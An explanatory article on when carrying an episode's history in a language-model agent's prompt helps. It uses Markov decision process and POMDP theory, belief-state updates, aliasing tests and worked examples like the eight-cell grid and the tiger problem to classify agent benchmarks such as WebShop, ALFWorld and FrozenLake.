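# When Working Memory Helps an AI Agent: Partially and Fully Observable Decision Problems

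## What an agent sees and what it remembers

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as buying a certain shirt on a shopping site, fixing a bug in code, or finding a mug in a simulated house and putting it in the sink. At each step the program sends the model some text, the model outputs an action, and the environment (the site, the code, the house) returns a result. The agent's builder has to decide how much of the earlier steps to include in that text. Most builders include everything, so each step takes more computation than the one before, and in some tasks this seems to make the agent perform worse.

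Operations researchers have studied chains of decisions with uncertain outcomes, called Markov decision processes, since the 1950s. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström described the harder case in which the decision-maker cannot observe everything that matters. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought these operations research techniques into artificial intelligence. A classical result establishes when a perfect decision-maker can ignore the past. How far this result applies to language models is a newer question that remains partly open.

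### The loop

On each pass through the loop, the program assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. The prompt contains a description of the task, whatever the program has kept from earlier steps, and the newest result from the environment. The model generates text that ends in an action, such as a click, a shell command or a move in a game. The program executes the action, collects the result and assembles the next prompt. The loop stops when the agent finishes or reaches a step limit.

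The model retains nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while the agent works, and each call starts from the prompt alone. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation with every request, and it lets them insert replies that the model never wrote. A developer can therefore give the model a false history, and the model has no record of its own to check it against.

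Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only the new part. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier input again when a developer links a request to earlier responses. The reasoning that a model produced before an earlier action is also lost unless the program sends it back, so OpenAI returns it in encrypted form for the developer to include in later requests.

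So the prompt grows with each step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each new turn's prompt in Codex, the company's coding agent, includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. If every step adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and companies bill by), the hundredth prompt contains about 50,000 tokens of steps, and the model has processed about 2.5 million over all hundred prompts.

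An example prompt from *MazeEval* (2025), a test in which language models walk through mazes, includes this kind of carried-over text. The prompt gives the agent's current position, the position of the goal and the number of free cells in each direction, followed by a numbered history of five moves with the openings that were visible from each cell along the way. If the program deleted this history, the model would still have its position and its goal, but it would have no record of where it had been or of the walls and openings now out of sight.

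### Working memory and longer-lived memory

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Working memory is whatever the agent carries from earlier steps of an episode into its next decision in that same episode, usually as text in the prompt. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HIAGENT*, separate it from "cross-trial" memory, which an agent accumulates over several attempts. They also write down the standard design as a formula. The agent is a rule

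π(aₜ | I, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, …, a₀, o₀)

which gives the probability of each possible action aₜ at step t. It depends on the instructions I, the current observation oₜ, and all earlier actions and observations. Strip out the working memory and what remains is π(aₜ | I, oₜ).

Authors define working memory differently. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) counts everything in the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, as working memory. Du sorts longer-lived stores into episodic memory (records of particular events), semantic memory (general facts distilled from those events) and procedural memory (reusable skills, such as a library of tested routines for the game Minecraft). Suppose a note from last month records that the user writes dates with the day first. The note becomes working memory under Du's definition once the program loads it into the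 prompt, but not under the narrower definition, because it comes from another episode.

The narrower definition fits the theory, which covers a single episode. An agent that doesn't need to remember its earlier moves in a maze might still benefit from having solved the same maze last week.

### A grid with eight cells

Consider a small board game in text:

```
S . . X
X X G X
```

The agent starts at S and wants to reach G. Each X is a pit that ends the episode. The only actions are "right" and "down", so the only route to G is right, right, down.

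The game has two versions. In the open version, the environment prints the map and a line such as "You are in column 2 of the top row" after every move. In the hidden version, the task description still contains the map and the starting cell, but the environment prints only "You moved right" or "You moved down" after a move.

The *state* is everything about the environment that, together with the agent's actions, determines what can happen next and with what probability. Here it is the agent's cell, since the map never changes. In other tasks the state contains less obvious things. The prompt in *MazeEval* includes a warning that the evaluation will end if the agent visits the same cell ten times, so the number of visits so far to each cell is part of that maze's state.

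The *observation* is what the agent receives at one step, either the whole state or part of it. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions change the state. The *history*, or trajectory, is the sequence of observations and actions so far in the episode. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from the information available to it, and a *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation.

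### The two decision problems

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple (S, A, r, P, p₀) and adds a discount factor γ to state the objective. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also includes O and Z, which describe what the agent observes.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | the eight cells |
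| A | the set of actions | right, down |
| P(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | 1 for moving right from column 1 to column 2; perhaps 0.8 if the floor were slippery |
| r(s, a, s′) | the reward for that transition | 1 for entering G, otherwise 0 |
| p₀(s) | the probability that the episode starts in state s | 1 for the cell S |
| γ | the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward | 0.9, say |
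| O | the set of possible observations | open version: the cells; hidden version: an opening message and the two "You moved" messages |
| Z(o, s′, a) | the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | hidden version: 1 for "You moved right" after any successful move right, whatever the cell |

The agent aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

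An MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which the observation equals the state. Formally, O = S, and Z assigns probability 1 to the observation o = s′. The open version of the grid is an MDP (the reprinted map never changes, so it adds no information). The hidden version has the same states, actions, dynamics and rewards, and differs only in O and Z.

Papers on language-model agents often leave Z out. Hu and colleagues, for instance, list states, observations, actions, a transition function and a reward function, but no symbol for how a state produces an observation. The omission is harmless as shorthand, but anyone who wants to classify a task needs Z, because the two versions of the grid differ in it.

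Both kinds of problem rest on the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier past does not help predict what comes next. For example, an agent in column 3 that moves down will reach the goal no matter how it got to column 3. Observations need not have this property. After the message "You moved right", moving down leads to a pit if that was the agent's first move right, and to the goal if it was the second.

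### Why the present state is enough

In a known MDP, where whoever works out the policy has P and r, some optimal policy uses only the current state. Grand-Clément includes this in what he calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", for problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and no deadline. The policy doesn't need to randomise, so it can be a table with one action per state.

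The reason lies in the Bellman equation. Write v(s) for the best expected discounted reward that any memoryless policy can collect from state s onwards. Then

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In the grid, column 3 has value 1 because moving down enters the goal, column 2 has value 0.9, and column 1 has value 0.81. The best actions in columns 1, 2 and 3 are right, right and down. A policy that picks the maximising action in every state achieves exactly v.

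Now suppose a policy can use the whole history, and its history so far ends in state s. Whatever it has stored, the available actions and the probabilities of the next states are the same. If it chooses at random, with odds that depend on the history, its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state is a weighted average of the terms inside the maximum, so it is at most v(s). Repeating the argument over H + 1 steps shows that the policy's discounted rewards so far, plus γᴴ⁺¹ times the value of the state it has reached, average no more than the value of its starting state. As H grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so the policy's expected total discounted reward is no higher than the table's.

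The appendix to *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) gives a different proof of the same equality. It first pairs each history-dependent policy with one that uses only the current state and the time step, then uses the Bellman equation to remove the dependence on the time step.

Grand-Clément also gives an argument that applies to all policies, not just optimal ones. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight according to γ. A memoryless policy can reproduce these weighted counts, and therefore the reward, by choosing each action in a state in proportion to its count. So for every history-dependent policy in an MDP, some memoryless policy does equally well from a given start, though it may have to randomise.

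With a deadline, the best action can depend on the time left as well as the current cell. Suppose the agent in the grid may also stop at any moment and collect half a point, with no discounting. In column 1 with three moves left, it should walk to the goal, but in the same cell with two moves left, it cannot get there and should take the half point. No policy based on the cell alone can do both. Grand-Clément gives every time step its own copy of each state, which in effect makes the time left part of the state. A memoryless policy is again enough if the environment prints the number of moves left. Otherwise, the agent has to count its past moves. This has some practical importance because most agent benchmarks impose a step limit.

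### What changes when the position disappears

In the hidden version, a memoryless policy must respond to "You moved right" the same way in columns 2 and 3. It falls into the pit in column 4 if it always moves right, and into the pit below column 2 if it always moves down. If it moves right with probability p and down otherwise, it wins only by moving right the first time and down the second, which has probability p(1 − p), at most one quarter.

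When the prompt includes the history, the agent counts the "You moved right" messages. One means it is in column 2, two mean column 3, and the agent wins every time. The history helps because the agent can reconstruct the state from it. In noisier problems, several states may be consistent with the history, and the best the agent can do is compute a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given the history.

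Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, built a larger pair of mazes on the same plan. In the fully observed maze, each message gives the positions of the goal and the agent, along with the adjacent walls. In the partially observed one, each message gives only the adjacent walls. The researchers scored agents on a scale where 100 is the maximum return and 50 is the average in their training data. GPT-4, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 78.2 in the fully observed maze and 60.4 in the partially observed one. The best method they trained, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called ILQL, fell from 99.9 to 76.3, and every other method also scored lower. These drops measure the effect of hiding the position. To measure the value of memory, one would have to compare agents with and without the history in the same maze.

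### The rule and its two halves

As a rule of thumb, the theory suggests that including an agent's history should improve results when the current observation hides part of the state, because the agent needs the history to reconstruct what is missing. When the observation shows the whole state, the history is redundant, so leaving it out should not hurt results and may improve them by removing a distraction.

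*TIDE* (February 2026) applied the rule to language-model agents in a diagnostic study of how they improve, or fail to, over an episode. Its partially observable example is WebShop, a simulated online shop, where memory is "essential for state reconstruction". Its fully observable example is FrozenLake, a grid with holes much like the one above. There, the environment's feedback makes the history redundant, and some models appear to process it as noise. The study supports both halves of the rule with measurements of how agents perform with and without their history.

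The theorem implies that an optimal agent loses nothing without the history in a fully observable task, but it gives no reason to expect a gain. A policy that may use the history can also ignore it, so the best policy with history is never worse than the best policy without it. If an agent does better after its builder deletes the history, the explanation must lie in how that agent processes text, and only experiments can establish it.

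The theorem's optimal policy and the counting argument's memoryless twin both exist mathematically, but deleting the history from a language model's prompt also does not turn the model into either one. The result is only how that model behaves with a shorter prompt. In the open grid, a model that misreads the map in column 3 might still choose the right move by using its earlier note that the route is right, right, down. A mistaken note could equally lead it into a pit.

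The half of the rule about hidden states has a similar gap, because an agent that has the history in its prompt may fail to use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes initial tests in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through partially observable grids. It backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. Neither more reasoning effort nor adding the model's earlier reasoning to the conversation history fixed this. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but repeated the other mistakes. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it dealt almost entirely with the current position and hardly ever with past actions. This finding is qualitative, and newer models have since overtaken both of these, but it separates having the history from acting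 on it, which the theory treats as the same thing.

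## How to tell whether a task hides part of its state

A builder can only apply the rule after finding out whether the task is partially or fully observable, and the name of the game doesn't settle that. The two versions of the eight-cell grid, for example, differ only in what the environment prints. The classification depends on the text that reaches the model at each step, which the program between the environment and the model can change. Cutting web pages off after the first 2,000 characters may hide facts that the environment supplied, and adding a line with the agent's position may reveal facts that the environment left out.

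At each step, the code behind *TIDE* separately stores the true state of the environment, the environment's observation, and the description of the state that goes into the model's prompt. Comparing the true state with the description in a log like this shows which parts of the state the description omits.

### A procedure

1. Take a real prompt from the middle of an episode and delete everything carried over from earlier steps. The task description, the list of actions and the newest result should remain.
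2. List the facts on which the right next action depends.
3. Look for each fact in the remaining text. The text may state it outright, or the fact may follow from what the text states.
4. For each missing fact, try to construct two histories that end in the same remaining text but call for different next actions.

If step 4 succeeds, the agent needs memory for that task, or the builder needs to add the missing fact to the prompt.

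This procedure checks whether the information is there, but not whether a model can use it. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) list the properties of a good state description, the first being that the agent can choose its action from the current description alone. They add that the format of a description doesn't show whether it has these properties, so one has to run an agent with it to find out. One of their tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The current arrangement of the disks determines the best move. When they replaced the history with a correct statement of the arrangement and the goal, two of three models scored higher than with the full history, but the smallest model's score fell from 0.20 to 0, on a scale where 1 means a solved puzzle.

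### Aliased situations

Two situations are *aliased* if they look the same to the agent but need different actions, like columns 2 and 3 of the hidden grid.

Let A\*(h) be the set of best next actions after history h. Suppose that h and h′ leave the same text in the prompt once the history is gone. They are aliased if A\*(h) and A\*(h′) have no action in common. If the sets overlap, the agent can take a shared action without knowing which history it has had. With three or more histories, each pair may share an action even though no action is in every set, as with {left, up}, {up, right} and {left, right}. In general, then, histories that leave the same text are aliased if no single action is best after all of them. This makes it much easier to show that a task has aliased situations than to show that it has none.

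Both histories should be ones the agent might produce. If two rooms look the same and one can be reached only by a wrong turn, a language model that takes wrong turns has to tell them apart, even though a perfect agent never would.

The test compares histories rather than states because memory can only supply what the agent has already observed. Suppose a mug is in one of two closed drawers and the agent has opened neither. The agent can't tell which drawer holds the mug from its current observation or its history, so it has to look.

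Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, give a formal counterpart for reinforcement learning (RL), in which agents learn from rewards. Take an event that begins at step tₑ and lasts Δt further steps, and a decision at step tᵣ that depends on it. The "correlation horizon" is

ξ = tᵣ − tₑ − Δt + 1

A horizon of 1 means the decision depends only on the current step. In the hidden grid, the agent's first "You moved right" arrives at step 1 and its decision to move down at step 2 depends on that message, so the horizon is 2 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. By their account, a task is Markov if and only if every horizon equals 1. They call a task "memory-intensive" only if every horizon is above 1. Many tasks fall between the two, with the agent needing the past for only some decisions.

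### Five environments

*TIDE* tests agents in five environments. It classes FrozenLake, BlocksWorld and Sudoku as MDPs, and ALFWorld and WebShop as POMDPs. Its appendix includes the instructions for each environment and the layout of a turn, but no sample observation. In that layout, the first turn contains the task and an observation, and each later turn contains only a new observation. The instructions give a maximum number of steps, but the layout has no slot for a step counter.

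**FrozenLake** has 100 small grids. The agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a target without falling into a hole. The instructions define map symbols for walls, empty cells, the target and the player, so the observation is evidently a map with the player marked on it. The right move depends on where the player, the target and the obstacles are, and the map shows all of these. Two histories that end in the same map call for the same move, so there is no aliasing. Oddly, the instructions list no symbol for holes. If the letter for walls marks the holes, the map still shows the whole state, but the instructions misdescribe the rules.

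**BlocksWorld** has 100 problems in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The right action depends on the current stacks, the goal arrangement and what the arm is holding. The fact to check is whether the observation reveals the held block, since the arm can't pick up a second one. An observation that lists only the blocks on the table and in the stacks might still reveal it. If the task description names all the blocks, the one missing from the list must be in the arm.

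**Sudoku** has 100 puzzles in which the agent fills the blank cells of a number grid. While every entry is correct, the current grid determines what can go where. After a mistake, the agent also needs to know which digits were clues in the original puzzle and which it wrote itself. Suppose a row contains two 5s, one a clue and the other the agent's mistake. Either 5 could be the mistake, so the same grid can need different corrections depending on its history. This only matters if the environment lets the agent overwrite its entries, which the instructions don't specify. If the original puzzle stays in the task description, the agent can check which 5 was the clue.

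**ALFWorld** is a simulated household described in text, with 140 tasks in *TIDE*'s selection. The agent walks to furniture, opens it, takes objects and heats, cools or cleans them. Objects come in and out of view, and *TIDE* measures how many steps pass between the agent last seeing an object and next using it. An aliased pair is easy to construct. In both histories, the agent needs a mug and is standing at an empty shelf. It has seen the mug in the sink in one history and on the desk in the other, so it should walk to a different place in each.

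WebShop contributes 500 shopping requests, such as one for a shirt in a certain size and colour below a certain price. The agent searches, clicks through result pages, selects options and buys. It sees only the current page, so it needs memory to compare a product with those on earlier pages. If the page text doesn't mark selected options, the agent may also need to remember whether it has already selected the size.

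Two rules in *TIDE*'s WebShop instructions refer directly to the agent's past actions. The agent should buy the first product on the page if it has fewer than three actions left, and it should almost never click "next" more than twice. On the same page of mediocre results, the agent should therefore open a promising product if it has ten actions left but buy the first one if it has two. As in the grid with a deadline, the agent has to count its earlier turns unless the page text includes a counter. Even with a counter, it would need to remember products on other pages.

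On the whole, then, *TIDE*'s labels look right for these five environments, although the one for Sudoku depends on what stays in the prompt.

### Facts that are easy to miss

Many environments track the number of steps or attempts remaining without printing it. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 17 tasks for models that accept images, avoids this problem. After every action, it prints the current step number and the number of steps remaining.

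A task can also hide what the agent is carrying. In Messenger, one of the games that Wong and colleagues used, the agent has to pick up a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. In their sample trajectory, each step includes a sentence on whether the agent has the message. Without that sentence, an agent standing between the message and the goal would not know which way to go. The same sample lists "sword 1 step away" without a direction, so an agent just west of the sword would read the same line as an agent just east of it. The agent would have to work out the direction from how the distance changed after earlier moves.

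Some actions take effect later or stay in force. Suppose a coding agent starts a test run in the background, and the terminal shows an empty prompt both before and after. If the agent has lost its history, it will start the run again. In *VisGym*'s pick-and-place task, a command to close the robot's gripper stays in force until the agent changes it, so the command is part of the state whether or not the camera image shows it.

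Goals can also refer to the past. Suppose an agent is told to "visit A, then B" and its observation shows the whole map and its position. In the corridor between A and B, it should head for A if it has not been there yet, and for B if it has, but the observation is the same in both cases. Since the reward r(s, a, s′) in an MDP can't depend on anything earlier than s, the state has to include whether the agent has already visited A. Adding a line such as "A visited: yes" to the observation would make this task fully observable. BabyAI, a grid world in Wong and colleagues' tests, has a task of this type, PickUpSeqGoTo, which combines picking up one object and going to another in a single instruction.

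### Needing feedback and having a hidden state

*TIDE* also calls MDPs "reasoning-bound", meaning that an agent can work out the solution without waiting for the environment's responses, and POMDPs "information-bound", meaning that the agent has to interact with the environment to get the information it needs. These names describe a different property from observability, so a fully observable task can be information-bound and a partially observable task can be reasoning-bound.

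The hidden grid is reasoning-bound by this definition, because the agent can work out the whole route from the task description before its first move. But it is also a POMDP, and an agent without memory usually loses.

The reverse case is the open grid with a slippery floor, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. No fixed sequence of moves is certain to work, so the agent has to read the environment's response after each move. But each response gives its exact position, so it can follow the table of best actions and forget everything else.

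The confusion does little harm in *TIDE*'s own experiments, because the puzzles that can be planned in advance also appear to have visible state. But it could mislead someone who applies the categories to a new task. For example, an agent might install software by following a known list of twenty commands, most of which print nothing when they succeed. The solution is known in advance, so the task looks reasoning-bound, and someone following the rule would delete the history. The agent would then not know which commands it had already run.

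Wang and colleagues use a better scheme. They separately label each task's observability as full or partial and its dynamics as known or unknown. All four combinations occur among their 17 tasks.

| Observability | Dynamics | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Known | 11 | Maze 2D: the agent sees the whole maze from above |
| Full | Unknown | 1 | Matchstick Rotation: the agent sees a matchstick and its target position, but not the scale that converts the numbers in its commands into movement |
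| Partial | Known | 3 | Maze 3D: the agent sees a maze from the inside, in first person |
| Partial | Unknown | 2 | MuJoCo Fetch: the agent moves a robot arm that it sees through two cameras |

The two mazes have the same goal and similar rules and differ mainly in what the agent sees, so the label has to describe the observation. A single label is not enough for Matchstick Rotation, because the agent sees the whole scene but still has reason to remember the effects of its earlier commands, which reveal the scale.

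Mathematically, one could also count the scale as a hidden part of the state, since it helps determine what happens next. But the separate label is useful because the agent can learn a fixed scale once and keep using it, whereas it has to track its position in a maze after every move.

Even good labels need checking. Wang and colleagues label Matchstick Equation, in which the agent repairs a false equation by moving matchsticks, as fully observable with known dynamics. One action, "undo", reverses the last move. The picture shows the current equation but not the last move, so the result of "undo" depends on the past, and the Markov property fails. The agent still doesn't need to remember the last move, because it can work out the shortest repair from the current equation and carry it out with ordinary moves. Histories that end in the same picture therefore don't require different actions,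 and the "fully observable" label is accurate enough for deciding how much history to keep.

### Tests on recorded data

Two methods from reinforcement learning look for hidden state in recordings of an agent at work, without anyone having to list the relevant facts.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* introduces a statistical test of the Markov property. The null hypothesis is that the recorded observations form an MDP. The alternative is that the next observation depends on several past steps or on a hidden state.

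The test uses two trained predictors. The forward predictor estimates the next observation from the current observation and action, and the backward predictor estimates the previous observation and action from the current ones. Their errors contain what the present doesn't reveal about the future and the past, respectively. If the two predictors' errors are correlated, the past contains information about the future that the present lacks, which violates the Markov property.

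To catch every kind of dependence and not only straight-line correlation, the test applies this idea to complex exponentials of the data. Write Sₜ for the observation at step t as a vector of numbers, and Xₜ for that observation together with the action. If the Markov property holds, then for all vectors μ and ν and every lag q ≥ 0,

E[ (exp(iμ·Sₜ₊q₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ₊q)) × (exp(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)) ] = 0

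Here φ is the forward prediction and ψ the backward one. The equation holds even if one of them is wrong, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in the learned predictors. The procedure draws many random pairs of μ and ν, estimates the left side for each pair at several lags, scales the estimates for the amount of data, and takes the largest. If that value exceeds a threshold found by simulation, the test rejects the Markov property. A researcher can then combine each observation with the one before it and test again, adding earlier observations until the test stops rejecting. If it still rejects after many have been added, a hidden state is the likely explanation.

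The test needs at least two trajectories, and its guarantees hold as either the number of trajectories or their length grows. It was designed for data such as health records, where one study may follow thousands of people and another may follow six people for eight weeks. It has three requirements that are awkward for a text agent:

- The observations must be vectors of numbers. A builder can convert text into vectors with another model, but if the conversion loses a relevant detail, the test may reject the Markov property for text that does contain the whole state.
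- The agent must follow a fixed policy that uses only the current observation. Recordings of an ordinary agent with its history in the prompt break this condition, so the builder would have to record new episodes without the history.
- The observations must have the same distribution at every step. In a task of twenty steps that starts far from the goal and ends at it, they don't.

The test also flags any prediction failure, including cases like "undo" where the failure need not affect a decision. It would be much better suited to an agent that monitors a server for weeks, reading a few numbers at each step, than to one that shops for shirts.

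The second method is the lambda discrepancy, which Allen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. It compares two estimates of an observation's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on under its current policy. The first estimate averages the rewards that actually followed the observation. The second adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant about the future. A parameter λ moves between the two estimates, from 1 for the first to 0 for the second.

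The hidden grid shows how they differ. Suppose an agent always moves right at the start, and after each "You moved right" message it tosses a fair coin to choose between right and down. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. In twelve typical episodes, the agent reads the message twelve times in column 2 and six times in column 3, and it reaches the goal three times. Each winning episode contains the message twice, so six of the eighteen messages lead to a win, and the average reward after a message is 1/3.

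With λ = 0, the calculation uses only what came directly after each message. Of the eighteen messages, six were followed by another message with the game still running, three by the goal and nine by a pit, so the value V satisfies V = (6V + 3)/18, which gives V = 1/4. The discrepancy is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. In the open grid, where columns 2 and 3 have separate observations, both methods give 1/4 for column 2 and 1/2 for column 3, so the discrepancy is zero.

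Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP and almost always nonzero in a broad class of POMDPs. One exception is an agent in the hidden grid that always moves right. It never wins, so both estimates are zero and the hidden position goes undetected. A discrepancy of zero is reassuring only if the agent varied its behavior and sometimes earned a reward.

This method needs many episodes with rewards, all collected under one fixed policy, but it doesn't need access to the true state. In a small text game, the same observation recurs often enough that a builder can average over its occurrences as above. But few pages in a web shop recur word for word, so the builder would have to train two models to estimate values from text, and a difference between their estimates could come from the models' errors instead of a hidden state.

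For most text agents, searching for aliased histories takes less work, and a builder with a simulator can automate part of the search. A program runs many episodes, groups the steps where the prompt without history was identical, and checks whether the true states within each group differ. If they do, a solver can compute the best actions for each state (*VisGym* includes a solver for every task). The solver has to list all the best actions, because confusing two states does no harm if they share a best action. If it returned only one action per state, the program could report a conflict where none exists.

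## How much of the past a hidden state requires

When a task hides part of its state, the builder must decide how much of the history the agent should keep. The full history is always enough for an agent to act optimally, but a much shorter record is often just as good. In the hidden grid, the agent needs only the number of times it has moved right. How short the record can be depends on what the observations reveal about the state.

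### Updating a belief

The standard replacement for the history is the belief state, which the agent can update one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current belief gives probability b(s) to each state s. The agent then takes action a and receives observation o. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Z(o, s′, a) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action leads to s′, averaged over the states the agent might have been in. The factor Z(o, s′, a) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Pr(o | a, b) is the numerator summed over all s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

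Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. At first, the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal.

Before the agent looks, cells 2 and 4 each have probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, because the agent may have moved from cell 1 to cell 2 or walked into the east wall at cell 4. Cell 1 has about 0.07, and the goal has the remaining 1/3, but the observation rules the goal out. Rescaling the other three gives 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After a second move east with no goal in sight, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think it is east of the goal, although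 both moves produced the same observation.

The belief is a sufficient summary of the history because the agent needs nothing else from the history to predict rewards and observations. The expected reward of an action is an average over states, weighted by b(s). The probability of the next observation is Pr(o | a, b), and the update formula computes the next belief from b, a and o alone. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan for the rest of the episode has the same expected reward after both.

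A POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent can always compute its current belief, so this MDP is fully observable. By the same Bellman argument as before, some optimal policy uses only that belief. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Åström's 1965 paper.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a policy can't be stored as a table with one row per belief. But with a fixed number of steps left, the expected reward of any plan is a linear function of the probabilities in the belief. The value of a belief is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which a computer can store. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, name Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 algorithm as the first to use this property.

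Computing a belief requires P and Z. A simulator's designer has both, but a language model shopping on a website does not. Most agents therefore keep the raw history and leave the model to infer the state. Others keep a running summary, and *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses such summaries as a source of beliefs about the hidden state.

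### The tiger problem

In a well-known small POMDP, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one, with equal probability for each, and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. In the *POMDP Tutorial* version, listening indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. The usual rewards are −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door, and −100 for opening the tiger's door.

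Listening doesn't move the tiger, so each update only reweights the two states. After one report of "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

After a second report of "left", the probability is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second report is "right" instead, the two reports cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

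Opening a door that is safe with probability p has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. This is positive only if p is above 10/11 (about 0.91). After one report, opening the apparently safe door loses 6.5 on average. After two agreeing reports, it gains about 6.7. The tiger's more likely position is the same in both cases, so an agent that stored only its best guess would not have enough information to decide whether to open the door.

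Whether the agent should open the door after two agreeing reports or listen again depends on what happens after a door opens. Suppose the game ends there, with no discounting. A third agreeing report would raise p to 0.995 and the expected reward for opening to 9.4. Listening until one side leads by three reports is worth about 7.8 on average, including the cost of listening, so the agent should keep listening. In another common version, the game restarts with a new tiger after each opening. With γ = 0.95, the agent should then open a door at a lead of two, because further listening delays later rewards.

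Each "left" report multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, and each "right" report divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports, regardless of their order, so a single integer can replace a history of any length.

A window of recent reports is a worse substitute. Suppose an agent remembers only its last two reports and opens a door as soon as they agree. After "right, left, left", it remembers the same two reports as after "left, left". But the "right" cancels one "left", so p is only 0.85 and opening the door loses 6.5 on average. In the version that ends when the agent first opens a door, this agent earns about 2.3 per game. An agent that waits for a lead of two earns about 4.0, and one that waits for a lead of three earns about 5.2, which is the best possible.

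### The cost of having no memory

An agent that acts on its current observation alone can lose an unlimited amount of reward. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example in which two states look identical to the agent.

The states are like two rooms with a door between them. The door is on the right side of the left room and on the left side of the right room. The agent receives a reward of R for walking through the door and −R for walking into a wall. The agent reads the same description in both rooms.

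An agent that knew which room it was in would walk back and forth through the door and collect R at every step, for a total of R/(1 − γ). A deterministic memoryless policy has to make the same move every time. At best it goes through the door once and then walks into a wall forever, losing R each time, for a total of R − γR/(1 − γ). The gap is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows.

Tossing a fair coin at every step does better. The agent gains R half the time and loses R half the time, so its expected total is zero, which beats every deterministic memoryless policy if γ is above one half. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

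| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Knows the room and always uses the door | 10 |
| Alternates right and left, starting with the wrong move | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 |
| Always makes the same move, starting with the right one | −8 |

The alternating policy has to remember only the agent's last move, yet it recovers most of the loss.

Randomising helps, as it did in the hidden grid, because it lets the agent sometimes act differently in places that look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues add that deterministic memoryless policies tend to get trapped in loops. The best policy doesn't always choose between actions with equal probability. In a three-state example from Sinha and Mahajan, with no useful observations, the best memoryless policy chooses one of its two actions with probability of about 0.39. An agent with its full history doesn't need to randomise, because some deterministic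 policy is then as good as any random one.

Another of their examples shows how much a step counter can help. The agent moves along a row of cells, each with one of two appearances. In each cell, the correct one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action can differ between cells that look alike. With γ = 0.9, the best deterministic memoryless policy earns about 4.0, compared with 10 for an agent with its full history. An agent that knows only the step number can also earn 10, because until it makes a mistake, it is always in the cell with that number. After a mistake, the step number no longer identifies the cell.

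Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In an MDP, one can choose the best action in each state separately once the values are known. With aliasing, a single choice has to cover several states, and the best choice for one observation depends on the choices made for the others.

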